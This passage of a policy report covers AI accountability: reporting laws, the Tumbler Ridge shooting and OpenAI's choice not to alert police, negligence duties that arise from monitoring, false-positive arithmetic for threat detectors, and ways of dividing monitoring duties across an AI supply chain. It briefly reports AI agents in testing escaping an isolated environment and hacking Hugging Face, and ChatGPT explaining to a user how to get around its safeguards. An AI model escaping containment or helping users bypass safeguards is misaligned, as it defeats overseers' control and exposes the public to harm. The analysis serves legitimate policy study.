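| Product Liability Directive; products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Makers of products and components | Nothing | The court and claimant, if a court orders disclosure | Compensation |
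| California SB 53; in force | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risks; critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Severe risks; safety incidents | A state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New York City Local Law 144; in force | Employers and employment agencies | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | The public, through a summary | $500 to $1,500 per violation |

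None of these laws requires anyone to measure how many people use AI or what they use it for. The Digital Services Act can give researchers access to some data from the largest services, but it doesn't require those measurements either. A developer doesn't have to find out how often people ask a chatbot for medical advice at home, or whether the advice helped them. Companies that use AI for programming, marketing or other work outside the high-risk list have no duty under these laws to check the results. The AI Act also excludes systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it doesn't apply to people who run an open-weight model at home for personal use.

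The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether different employers keep rejecting the same people. The Omnibus allows employers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity to look for bias in the software, but the same article states that they are not obliged to do so.

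## Does a company that measures use have to act on what it finds?

Most duties to report incidents concern harm that has already happened. A company that monitors its users may also find someone who seems to be planning harm, and must then decide whether to tell anyone. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Her messages described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Some thought she might be dangerous and wanted to alert the Canadian police.

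Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that OpenAI's policy was to tell the police only if there were signs of "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The company decided that the messages did not meet this standard, and it banned the account without reporting it. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two Canadian ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) add that OpenAI worried about "over-enforcement", since a young person could be harmed if officers arrived unannounced.

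Van Rootselaar then used a second account. According to the Greek news site Dnews, OpenAI says it did not know about this account until after the shooting.

On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

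The people suing OpenAI claim that its safety team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders vetoed this. They say the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, and that the company put its reputation first. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

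Nobody can be sure that a report would have prevented the attack. The police already knew Van Rootselaar, as Diab points out in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* They had answered several mental-health calls at her home and had seized guns there, and the lawful owner had petitioned to get them back. Doctors had hospitalised her against her will more than once.

### What has happened since

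By early March, according to Diab, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised Canada's AI minister a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), advice from privacy, mental-health and police experts on high-risk cases, and a review of past cases. OpenAI also wrote that it would report messages like Van Rootselaar's under its revised rules. Altman apologised to the town in an open letter in April. In late May, Giansante noted that OpenAI had not yet published a plan for carrying out its promises.

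Canadian privacy law let OpenAI warn the police in an emergency but did not require it to, and US law is similar. Giansante found in May that Canada still had no clear legal framework for what AI companies must do when they detect danger. Owen and Hayes had asked the government in February to include chatbots in a new online harms law, with a regulator to enforce it. The minister planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's model. The RCMP's investigation was still open in December.

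Most of the argument has moved to the courts. The parents of a badly wounded girl sued in March, and seven more cases followed in April. Thirty people who were at the school sued on 2 September, after OpenAI left mediation, according to British Columbia's premier in Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province then sued OpenAI in a US federal court in California. According to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026), the province wants the company to pay for a new school, accept independent checks of its safety practices and automatically cut off some violent conversations.

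On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss 41 suits, arguing that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, that the company had no duty to tell the police, and that ChatGPT is a service and not a product (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026). It has separately asked to move the cases to British Columbia, a request that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear on 17 December.

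On 3 December Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be made public, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed by citing the US Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of users' messages, but Corley found the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims anything.

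### How knowledge can create a duty

Most of these suits rest at least partly on negligence. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. Courts rarely expect a defendant to guard against a danger the defendant could not have foreseen.

The case for holding OpenAI responsible is that its scan of conversations for signs of violence flagged one user, and employees read what she had written. The company then had specific grounds for concern and could have warned the police with little effort. A company that had never scanned conversations would have had no such grounds.

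Foreseeability alone is rarely enough to create a duty, however. US courts don't generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker. California's best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), where the state's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim of a patient who poses a serious danger. One plaintiff, whose wife died in the attack, relies on this kind of duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

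That is true, but it may not settle the matter. Therapists owe the duty partly because patients confide in them and partly because therapists are trained to judge threats. People confide in ChatGPT too, but it is much less clear whether OpenAI's reviewers could judge a threat from a transcript. Diab doubts it, since clinicians also consider a person's history and access to weapons.

US product law offers another route. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow, says a seller may have to warn people about a danger even after the sale. The duty arises when a reasonable seller would give a warning because:

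- it knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know about the risk
- it can get a warning to them, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

This rule fits a fault in the product better than a dangerous customer. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT explained to Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If monitoring shows that a chatbot does this, the developer knows about a defect that it could fix or warn about. The second condition is harder to meet for the attack itself, because OpenAI says that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. And if Corley agrees that ChatGPT is a service, the rule may not apply.

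The Restatement's commentary treats constant monitoring of products in use as usually too burdensome to require of sellers. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices are an exception, and have traditionally had to keep testing and monitoring their products after the sale. So the maker of an ordinary product can owe a warning because of something it learned, while a competitor that never checked may not owe one.

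### Why a company might prefer not to look

A company can argue in its defence that it did not know about a harmful use, as OpenAI did in another case. In April 2025 a gunman attacked Florida State University, and a woman later sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. OpenAI answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By late November it was also asking the court to dismiss several amended suits.

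OpenAI can't make that argument as easily in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because its own employees read the messages eight months beforehand. A lawyer advising another AI company might conclude that the company would be safer not building a detector at all.

Records can help a defendant too. Because OpenAI had kept the messages, it could point out that none mentioned the school and that daily use fell from an average of about 30 messages between January and October 2025 to about three from November. But a company has to decide whether to keep records before it knows which side they will help, and Corley's order shows that private logs can become public.

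California's suit against OpenAI makes it look less attractive for a company to avoid finding out what its systems do. *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns OpenAI's own testing, not its customers' use. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that its agents were already escaping.

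The word "missed" means the state faults OpenAI even if the company did not notice the signs, not only if it noticed and ignored them. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, and the attorney general presents this as evidence of poor monitoring.

The state also argues that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models closely. A company that made no such claim would avoid this argument, but it could still face the other one, that dangerous testing is a public nuisance.

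Yet the same suit also gives companies a reason not to count incidents. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, and the complaint now includes that figure. The attorney general also cites OpenAI's published finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that California has singled it out. A rival that keeps no count may indeed have had just as many incidents. But the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of its incidents, so the state is not penalising openness alone.

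Courts can narrow the advantage by asking what a company ought to have known. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions put other companies on notice. On their reading of the case law, the test is whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. They have a reason to stress the risk, because they are proposing their own legal and technical system to control such agents, but the principle is old. After Tumbler Ridge, any large chatbot company would struggle to argue that it could not imagine a user planning a shooting, though it could still argue that it had no way of knowing which user.

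### How many innocent people a detector would flag

Finding that user is difficult even with a very good detector. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A detector catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 99 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people (0.001 × 99,999,900), so only about one in 1,000 flagged people is an attacker.

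Innocent users outnumber attackers by a million to one, so even a detector with a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Many of the people wrongly flagged will be writing crime novels, playing out scenes from video games or venting about a bad week.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alarms. If they clear 99% of the innocent people and 10% of the attackers, they would send the police about 1,090 names, 89 of them attackers.

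| Stage in the invented example | Attackers | Innocent people | Attackers as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Referred after human review | 89 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Referred, with a worrying police file | About 45 | About 10 | About 4 in 5 |

A large company can afford this. At 15 minutes a case, the first review takes about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for 16 people. If a dozen people, the number who reviewed Van Rootselaar's messages, then spent an hour discussing each of the 1,090 referrals, the company would need about eight more staff. ChatGPT has ten times as many users as this example, so OpenAI might need ten times the staff. It would also have to repeat the work as people sent new messages.

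The greater harm would be to users. Company employees would read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, and the police might visit 1,000 of them. Some of those visits could go badly, especially if the person is in distress or the officers expect a gunman.

The table's last row shows why a report could still be worth making. Suppose half of the attackers already have a police file that mentions violence or seized guns, compared with 1% of the innocent people. An officer who checked the names against those files would find about 45 attackers and ten innocent people. Diab argues that OpenAI saw only a chat window while the police knew about the hospital stays and the guns. That is a good reason not to let OpenAI make the final judgement, but also a reason to pass the messages to someone who could combine them with the other evidence. The check would unfairly direct suspicion at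 people with a history of mental illness, most of whom will never hurt anyone. It would also miss the half of the attackers whom the police don't know.

The same example shows why a company has an incentive not to look. The reviewers wrongly cleared ten attackers. The company has a record that it noticed each of them, read their messages and did nothing, which is what the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI did. If the police stop some of the other 89, the potential victims will never know they benefited. A company with no detector prevents none of the attacks, but it also has no such records that could be used against it.

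### Reporting laws and expert panels

Van Dort would make reporting compulsory, and takes the US law on child sexual abuse material as a model. Under that law, a company that learns of such material on its service must report it to a national tipline, which passes the report to the police. Companies that don't report it face fines of up to $850,000, or $600,000 if they have fewer than 100 million monthly users. She also cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to tell the authorities about serious threats to life, although this requirement may not cover private chats with a bot.

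The comparison with child abuse images has a weakness. Those images are themselves illegal, whereas a violent message may be fiction, and someone has to predict what its writer will do. Diab expects that companies facing penalties for not reporting would report anything doubtful, and that the police, already short of time, would have to sort through the reports. In the invented example, a company that skipped human review and referred every flag would send the police 100,000 names.

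Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a report only when a user names a target and has a weapon or a date in mind. But a rule that narrow would probably have missed Van Rootselaar, if OpenAI is right that she never mentioned the school. Van Dort accepts that a reporting law might not resolve a case like hers.

The child-abuse law also leaves companies with an incentive not to look, because it applies only when a company actually knows about the material and does not require anyone to search for it. The reason is probably constitutional. If the government forced companies to search private messages, US courts might treat the companies as agents of the police and apply the same limits to their searches as to police searches.

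For borderline cases, Van Dort suggests that a panel of independent experts decide whether to involve the police. Canada already does something similar with money laundering. Banks report suspicious transactions to a central agency, which decides what to pass on. A panel would apply the same standard to every company and have no corporate reputation to protect. In the invented example, it would receive about 1,090 cases after each company's own review, or about 21 a week if they arrived evenly over a year.

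Diab grants that a panel could reduce over-reporting, but says it would still work from incomplete information and depend on companies scanning millions of conversations. Letting the panel consult police or health records would partly solve the problem of incomplete information and improve its judgements. But it would also make the panel more alarming, since a public body would be matching people's private chats with their medical histories.

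### Protection for companies that look

Lawmakers could address the incentive directly by protecting companies that monitor responsibly. For example, the law could bar courts from treating a flag as proof of negligence if the company reviewed it within two days and followed an approved procedure. Companies would then have less to fear from the ten cases their reviewers got wrong.

For this protection to be fair, a regulator would have to set or approve the threshold. If the company could write its own procedure, OpenAI might have qualified in June 2025 simply by applying its own threshold. The families would then have lost much of their case, and might never have seen the records. The protection should cover honest mistakes in applying the threshold but not a decision to ignore it.

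Owen and Hayes want a regulator for broader reasons. They would require chatbot companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them and disclose how they flag conversations and when they call the police. Canadian officials would then have known OpenAI's threshold before the shooting. They accept that OpenAI's worry about police at the door was "not entirely unreasonable", but object to a company deciding alone when to call the police.

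They are also wary of compulsory reporting. It would make companies disclose private conversations on a scale that is hard to reconcile with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, and it would apply only when violence was already close. Diab warns that people may also stop confiding in chatbots if they think a message could bring the police, and some of them may have nobody else to talk to.

Supporters of reporting can reply that the scanning already happens. OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar though no law required it to, and users had little idea what would trigger a call to the police. With a published rule, they would at least know. This reply addresses the complaint about secrecy better than the one about surveillance, because a legal duty would make permanent the scanning that companies can now stop at any time.

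### Penalties for deliberate ignorance

The remaining option is to punish companies that avoid finding out. Under the US doctrine of wilful blindness, a court can already treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. An email from a manager ordering staff to switch off a detector because "we'd have to report what it finds" would be strong evidence.

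Few companies would write that email. Most could cite a respectable motive, such as cost or privacy, and often it would be the real one. Hosts offer zero data retention, for example, because customers ask for it. Wilful blindness also requires suspicion, so the doctrine does not apply to a company that never thought about the problem.

A duty to do a reasonable amount of monitoring, as drug makers must, would be easier to enforce. A regulator could check whether a company had a detector, tested it and had enough reviewers, without having to prove what any manager was thinking. The duty could exclude low-risk private chats and vary with a company's size, since a start-up can't employ 16 reviewers.

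Whether a company knew about a problem matters less where the law holds it liable either way. Under US employment law, for example, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes one group even if it neither intended nor noticed the effect. An employer that uses the CV product therefore gains little in court by not checking whom the ranking rejects, though applicants who never learn of a problem won't sue.

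## Who answers for harm under each way of dividing the work?

An employer that is liable regardless of what it knew has a reason to ask the seller whether the CV ranking is fair. The seller may not know and can pass the question to the developer, which may truthfully reply that it doesn't know how the seller uses the model. Someone still has to decide which company should have found out, and the specialists at NIST's workshops left open who should monitor a system after release.

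### Cheap prevention, profit and independence

One answer is that duties should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this principle for accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). The argument runs as follows:

1. Society should keep the combined cost of harm and of preventing harm as low as possible.
2. Some parties can prevent a particular harm more cheaply than others.
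3. A company that has to pay for a harm will prevent it if prevention costs less.
4. The law should therefore make the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it.

If testing the CV product for bias would cost each of the 40 employers $5,000, and the seller could run one test for all of them for $20,000, giving the seller the duty saves $180,000. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, cites a 1916 case about a car with a faulty wheel. New York's highest court held that the Buick Motor Company had to run simple tests on the car's parts before selling it, when neither the buyer nor the local dealer could see how Buick made it. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, so its closest counterpart here is the seller, which puts someone else's model into its product.

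The argument assumes that the company will have to pay. But a rejected applicant who suspects nothing makes no claim, so the seller may save its $20,000. Prevention can also require two companies, as when a recruiter notices the problem but only the developer can retrain the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that holding a party accountable is coherent only if that party has both knowledge and control. Sometimes the victim can prevent the harm most easily. An applicant could hide a career break in five minutes, but few people would accept a rule that made her responsible for doing so. Calabresi himself treated justice as a limit on what the law may do to cut costs.

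A different principle gives the duties to whoever profits:

1. A company that sells or uses AI gains from an activity that puts other people at risk.
2. It is unfair for the company to keep the gains and leave the losses to people who never agreed to the risk.
3. Those who profit should therefore pay to find and repair the harm, in proportion to what they gain.

Profit is a poor guide to who should do the work, although dividing the work that way seems fair. Suppose the employers save $1.2 million a year in recruiters' time and pay the seller $400,000, of which the seller passes $40,000 to the developer. Leaving aside other costs, the developer receives about 3% of the total gain, although only the developer can retrain the model. A volunteer who gives a model away gains nothing, so they would have no duties. A company that profits from a system also has a reason to avoid looking for problems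 with it.

The case for independence starts from a familiar observation about judges:

1. People who judge their own conduct have a reason to find it acceptable.
2. Outsiders can't correct for this if the same people also choose the measure and hold the records.
3. Someone else should therefore do the judging.

Weidinger and colleagues add a technical reason in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Developers improve whatever they measure often, so a test they know well becomes a target and stops being a good measure (Goodhart's law). They conclude that developers should not see the tests that others rely on for assurance.

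However, the argument shows only that someone other than the company should judge. The company could still collect the data if an outsider can check it. Outsiders see less than the company does, and they may depend on it for fees or access. An outside body must also answer to someone for its mistakes.

The principles conflict only if one party has to do everything. Being able to prevent harm easily is mainly a reason for a party to look for problems and fix them, profiting is mainly a reason for it to fund the work, and being independent is mainly a reason for it to judge the result. Different parties can do these jobs, but then each can more easily blame the others for a failure.

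### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands, which Bovens describes in public bodies, goes back to *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) by the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Thompson thought it too crude to blame only the person at the top, and argued that blaming the whole organisation lets individuals escape responsibility. He would hold people responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance they could not reasonably have avoided. Almost everyone in the CV chain can plead ignorance, so by his test their responsibility depends on whether they could reasonably have avoided that ignorance.

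Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Many people had contributed to the machine and its safety checks, so it was hard to blame any one of them. She also described excuses people make, such as treating software faults as inevitable or blaming the computer. She proposed separating accountability from the duty to compensate, because otherwise people stop asking who did what once a victim has been paid.

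Naming a company does not solve the problem, because responsibility is divided among many people inside it too. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions that prevent accountability for AI. One is that several teams or levels of management share responsibility, so nobody can identify who should answer. Others include gaps between organisations and people treating the AI itself as if it were partly to blame.

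### Where engineers place responsibility

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. Most accepted that AI could cause harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job.

Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. A researcher who had designed a general way to improve models saw no particular danger in it beyond the misuse possible with any machine learning. Someone else compared such work to making equipment that produces pipes, which a customer then uses for gun barrels. Further along, an engineer had built a translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath, and he expected the next engineer to understand the risk of bias. In his view, "the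 final responsibility lies at the client's side". Closer to the users, a technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers kept him away from customers.

Widder and Nafus trace these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody needs to understand all of them. Modularity makes large systems possible but also gives engineers a respectable reason not to ask what happens outside their own part. Growth has a similar effect. One participant knew all his clients but doubted that anyone could keep track of what 10,000 clients did. At several companies, ethics assessments fell to contractors or to people who could not refuse. One engineer said that nobody had given him time to think about the subject.

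The same people acted differently when they had a reason to look further. One team removed components that would have made it easier to turn its face detector into a tool for identifying people. An engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts and realised that the proposed system would track their breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing.

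These interviews show how people explain their duties, but they don't measure how often those people miss harm. Widder and Nafus recruited some participants through their own contacts, and all but one of the participants were men. They published before ChatGPT's release, so companies may have reorganised the work since. But their account agrees with *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), which found that developers left the main responsibility to users, no matter how responsible the developers themselves seemed.

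Widder and Nafus suggest that companies could keep building systems from separate parts and define each person's duties more clearly, strengthen the connections between companies, or abandon modular development and build each system with the people it affects. To strengthen the connections, companies could use contracts and shared documents, with each company adding what it learns to a record passed along with the model. Strengthening connections leaves existing products in place, but Widder and Nafus warn that it gives people harmed by a system no built-in way to be heard.

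### Two proposals from 2023

Weidinger and colleagues were writing about evaluation in general, including tests before release. They separate what a model can do, how people use it in a particular setting, and how it affects society. In their scheme, developers have the primary responsibility, public bodies look at effects on society, and the parties share some duties. Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluation to have consequences, so each company would need a skilled team, separate from the people who build the system, that reports in time to change a decision.

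The weak point is that public bodies could be given the duty to study effects on society without the means to carry it out. They need the usage records that companies hold, which no government could routinely obtain when Stein and Dunlop looked in 2024.

Brown instead would have regulators consider what information each party can pass on, who has the best incentives to deal with a risk, who is best placed to deal with it, and what contracts can settle. In one of his examples, which is close to the CV product, a company adapts a developer's model for recruitment and sells the result to employers. Brown would make the developer test its model for bias, because only the developer has the necessary access. The developer would also have to publish the results in a "model card", a document that describes a model's tests and limits. The recruitment company would test its own version, and employers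 could show both sets of results to the equality regulator.

Later research makes the developer's test look less informative. *Position is Power* gave six commercial models identically worded information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Moving the information could change how a model ranked people in decisions about who should receive a resource. A developer could therefore pass its own bias test and still supply a model that ranks people unfairly under the seller's instructions. The seller has to test the whole product, but it can't see any instructions the developer has added.

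Brown accepts that contracts are another difficulty. A small seller usually takes a large developer's terms unchanged, and those terms may leave the seller with most of the liability. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. They make the broader point that the responses available to a victim depend partly on the market, such as whether one company owns the whole chain or many compete within it.

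### Five ways to divide the work

In the table, "layered duties" means each party has its own task. A "named handover" is a written rule that specifies which finding a party must pass on, to which person and by when. The sender stays answerable until the recipient confirms.

| Division | Who explains | Who judges | Who pays | How blame can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | A regulator or court | The developer, which may raise its prices | The developer says a customer misused the model |
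| Deployer alone | The seller or the employer | A regulator or court | The deployer, however small | The deployer blames a model it could not inspect |
| Outside body alone | The outside body explains its findings; companies explain when it asks | The outside body | Taxpayers or a levy for the checks; companies for harm, if a court orders it | Companies say they passed inspection; the inspector says they hid records |
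| Overlapping duties | Every party, each for the whole | A regulator or court | Each for its own checks; a court divides compensation | Each says it expected another to act |
| Layered duties with named handovers | Each party, for its task and its warnings | An outside body that can read the warnings | Each for its own checks; compensation follows the missed task | The parties dispute whether a warning was clear |

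If the developer is responsible for everything, one repair can reach thousands of products. But the developer doesn't see whom employers hire, and it may be hard to punish. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Cobbe and colleagues warn that so many companies may come to depend on a few AI providers that those providers become "too big to fail". A regulator that wanted to suspend such a provider would have to consider the effect on every hospital and employer that relies on it.

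In 2022, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, European civil society groups opposed moving all the duties to the companies that use a model. In an open letter that Brown cites, they argued that this would make AI less safe because those companies lack the skills and access to change the model. The groups still wanted the companies to handle human oversight and record-keeping, since the companies are closest to the people affected.

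An outside body has no product to protect, but if it does all the measuring, companies may stop looking for problems themselves and assume that passing an inspection fulfills their duty. The body would also be judging the results of its own search, so nobody would be well placed to notice what it had missed.

When companies have overlapping duties, each has a chance to catch a problem, and an applicant can complain to any of them. But each company may rely on the others to act. Brown calls this a "diffusion of responsibility" and cites a classic study of bystanders in emergencies.

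Layered duties address that danger by making it clear who should have acted. But a developer and an employer could each do their assigned tasks and still leave a harm that neither was assigned to prevent. One party therefore has to answer for any harm that these duties don't cover. For a product built on someone else's model, the seller seems the best choice, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and has contracts with both the developer and the employer.

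### What the division could be worth

A simple calculation shows how much can depend on the way companies work together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a fault in a product would cause $10 million of harm unless someone finds it and acts. The value of monitoring is then

value = (chance of detection × chance of action × harm) − cost

| Arrangement | Detection | Action | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
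| Developer alone | 0.4 | 0.5 | $0.2m | $1.8m |
| Deployer alone | 0.7 | 0.3 | $0.5m | $1.6m |
| Outside body alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | $0.6m | $2.1m |
| Developer and deployer both look; the outside body checks that they act | 0.82 | 0.8 | $1.3m | $5.26m |
| Developer and deployer rely on each other | 0.44 | 0.3 | $0.7m | $0.62m |

The deployer is the most likely to find the fault but the least likely to act on it. The outside body finds it less often and usually acts when it does. The developer misses the fault with probability 0.6 and the deployer with probability 0.3, so if they look independently, both miss it with probability 0.18 and at least one finds it with probability 0.82.

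In the last row, each company assumes that the other is checking. The developer's chance of detection falls to 0.2 and the deployer's to 0.3, so their combined chance is 0.44 (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Together they achieve less than either would alone, and would even if they spent nothing, because the value before costs is only $1.32 million.

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from the formula multiplying detection by action. If the companies went back to looking independently but still acted on only 30% of what they found, the value would be $1.76 million. If the outside body instead raised the share acted on to 80% while detection stayed at 44%, the value would be $2.22 million. Both changes together bring it to $5.26 million.

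The result depends more on the outside body's influence than on the assumption that the companies detect faults independently. If the deployer found everything that the developer found, joint detection would be 0.7 and the value would still be $4.3 million. The outside body has to raise the chance of action above about 0.41, or the three-party arrangement is worth no more than the outside body alone. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that outside checks can change behaviour, but the regulator there could cut off a factory's electricity.

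When the harm is below about $2.4 million, monitoring by the developer alone gives the best value, because the other parties' checks cost more than they save. For example, three layers of monitoring would make little sense for an application that suggests recipes.

The formula includes benefits to everyone, but a company counts only its own. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, it gains nothing overall from monitoring (0.4 × 0.5 × $1 million, minus the $0.2 million cost). The deployer would lose $0.29 million if it also expected to bear a tenth. Neither would choose to monitor, however much the public would gain.

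The calculation leaves out false alarms and the loss of privacy, and it assumes that action prevents all the harm. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real AI product. Widder and Nafus's interviews make mutual reliance plausible but can't show that it would halve detection.

### The CV product under layered duties

The table applies layered duties to the CV product. Some jurisdictions already require some of these duties by law, but no law combines them all.

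| Party | What it measures | Whom it tells | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How each new version of the model ranks pairs of CVs that differ in one detail | The seller, before the version changes | Faults in the model, and changes it did not announce |
| Seller | Rankings by group across all 40 employers, and people whom the product keeps ranking low | The employers and, if the model seems to be the cause, the developer | The whole product, and anything the list leaves out |
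| Employer | A random sample of low-ranked CVs, and its own interviews and hires | The seller; also applicants, who learn that software ranked them | Its hiring decisions |
| Auditor | A random part of the other parties' checks, repeated | The public authority | The accuracy of its report |
| Public authority | Whether warnings led to action | The public | Its own failure to act on a warning |

Suppose the woman who applied to 15 of the employers and came near the bottom each time has a two-year career break. No employer could see the pattern, so finding it is the seller's job. Each month the seller lists people who have applied to ten or more employers without reaching the top 20, and finds that many of them have career breaks.

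The seller then looks for the cause. It takes a set of CVs with career breaks, fills the gap in a copy of each and runs both versions through the product. Suppose the gap lowers a CV by 60 places out of 200, and still lowers it by 50 when the seller repeats the test without its own system prompt. Most of the effect then comes from the model or from instructions that the developer added, and the seller needs the developer to find out which.

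A named person at the seller sends these results to a named person at the developer, who has 14 days to confirm receipt and say what the developer will do. The seller warns the 40 employers on the same day, so that recruiters can read the lower-ranked CVs while they wait. If the developer doesn't reply, the seller reports the problem to the authority. Once the developer has confirmed receipt, it answers for any delay in repairing the model, and the seller still answers for continuing to sell a ranking it knows is unfair.

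The woman deals only with the employers, because each made its own decision about her and she knows their names. She should not have to work out which company wrote which instruction. An employer that unlawfully rejected her compensates her and recovers the money from whichever company missed its task. If the seller had never run its monthly check, it would reimburse the employer. If the seller had warned the employer in March and recruiters were still reading only the top 20 in June, the employer would bear the cost. If the developer had known about the fault and said nothing, it would repay the others.

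That last step depends on the contracts. A developer's standard terms might exclude any such claim, and a small seller could do little about it. Brown points to the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which proposed stopping software makers from escaping liability through contracts. Lawmakers would probably need to pass a similar rule for AI developers, or the cost would stay with the employers and the seller even when the developer was at fault.

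The arrangement also poses a risk to applicants. To find people whom the product keeps ranking low, the seller must link their applications across employers, which creates a record that could be misused. The seller should keep that record apart from the ranking software so that earlier rejections can't affect later scores.

The handovers could also become the kind of paperwork that Widder and Nafus's participants gave to contractors. Naming someone on a form achieves little if that person can't stop anything, so the seller's named person should have the power to switch off the ranking. The auditor could test the system by sending a false warning and timing the response.

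If the seller ran an open-weight model on its own servers, there might be no developer to warn. The seller would then have to run the developer's tests as well as its own. If it could not correct the model, it would have to replace the model or stop ranking applicants.
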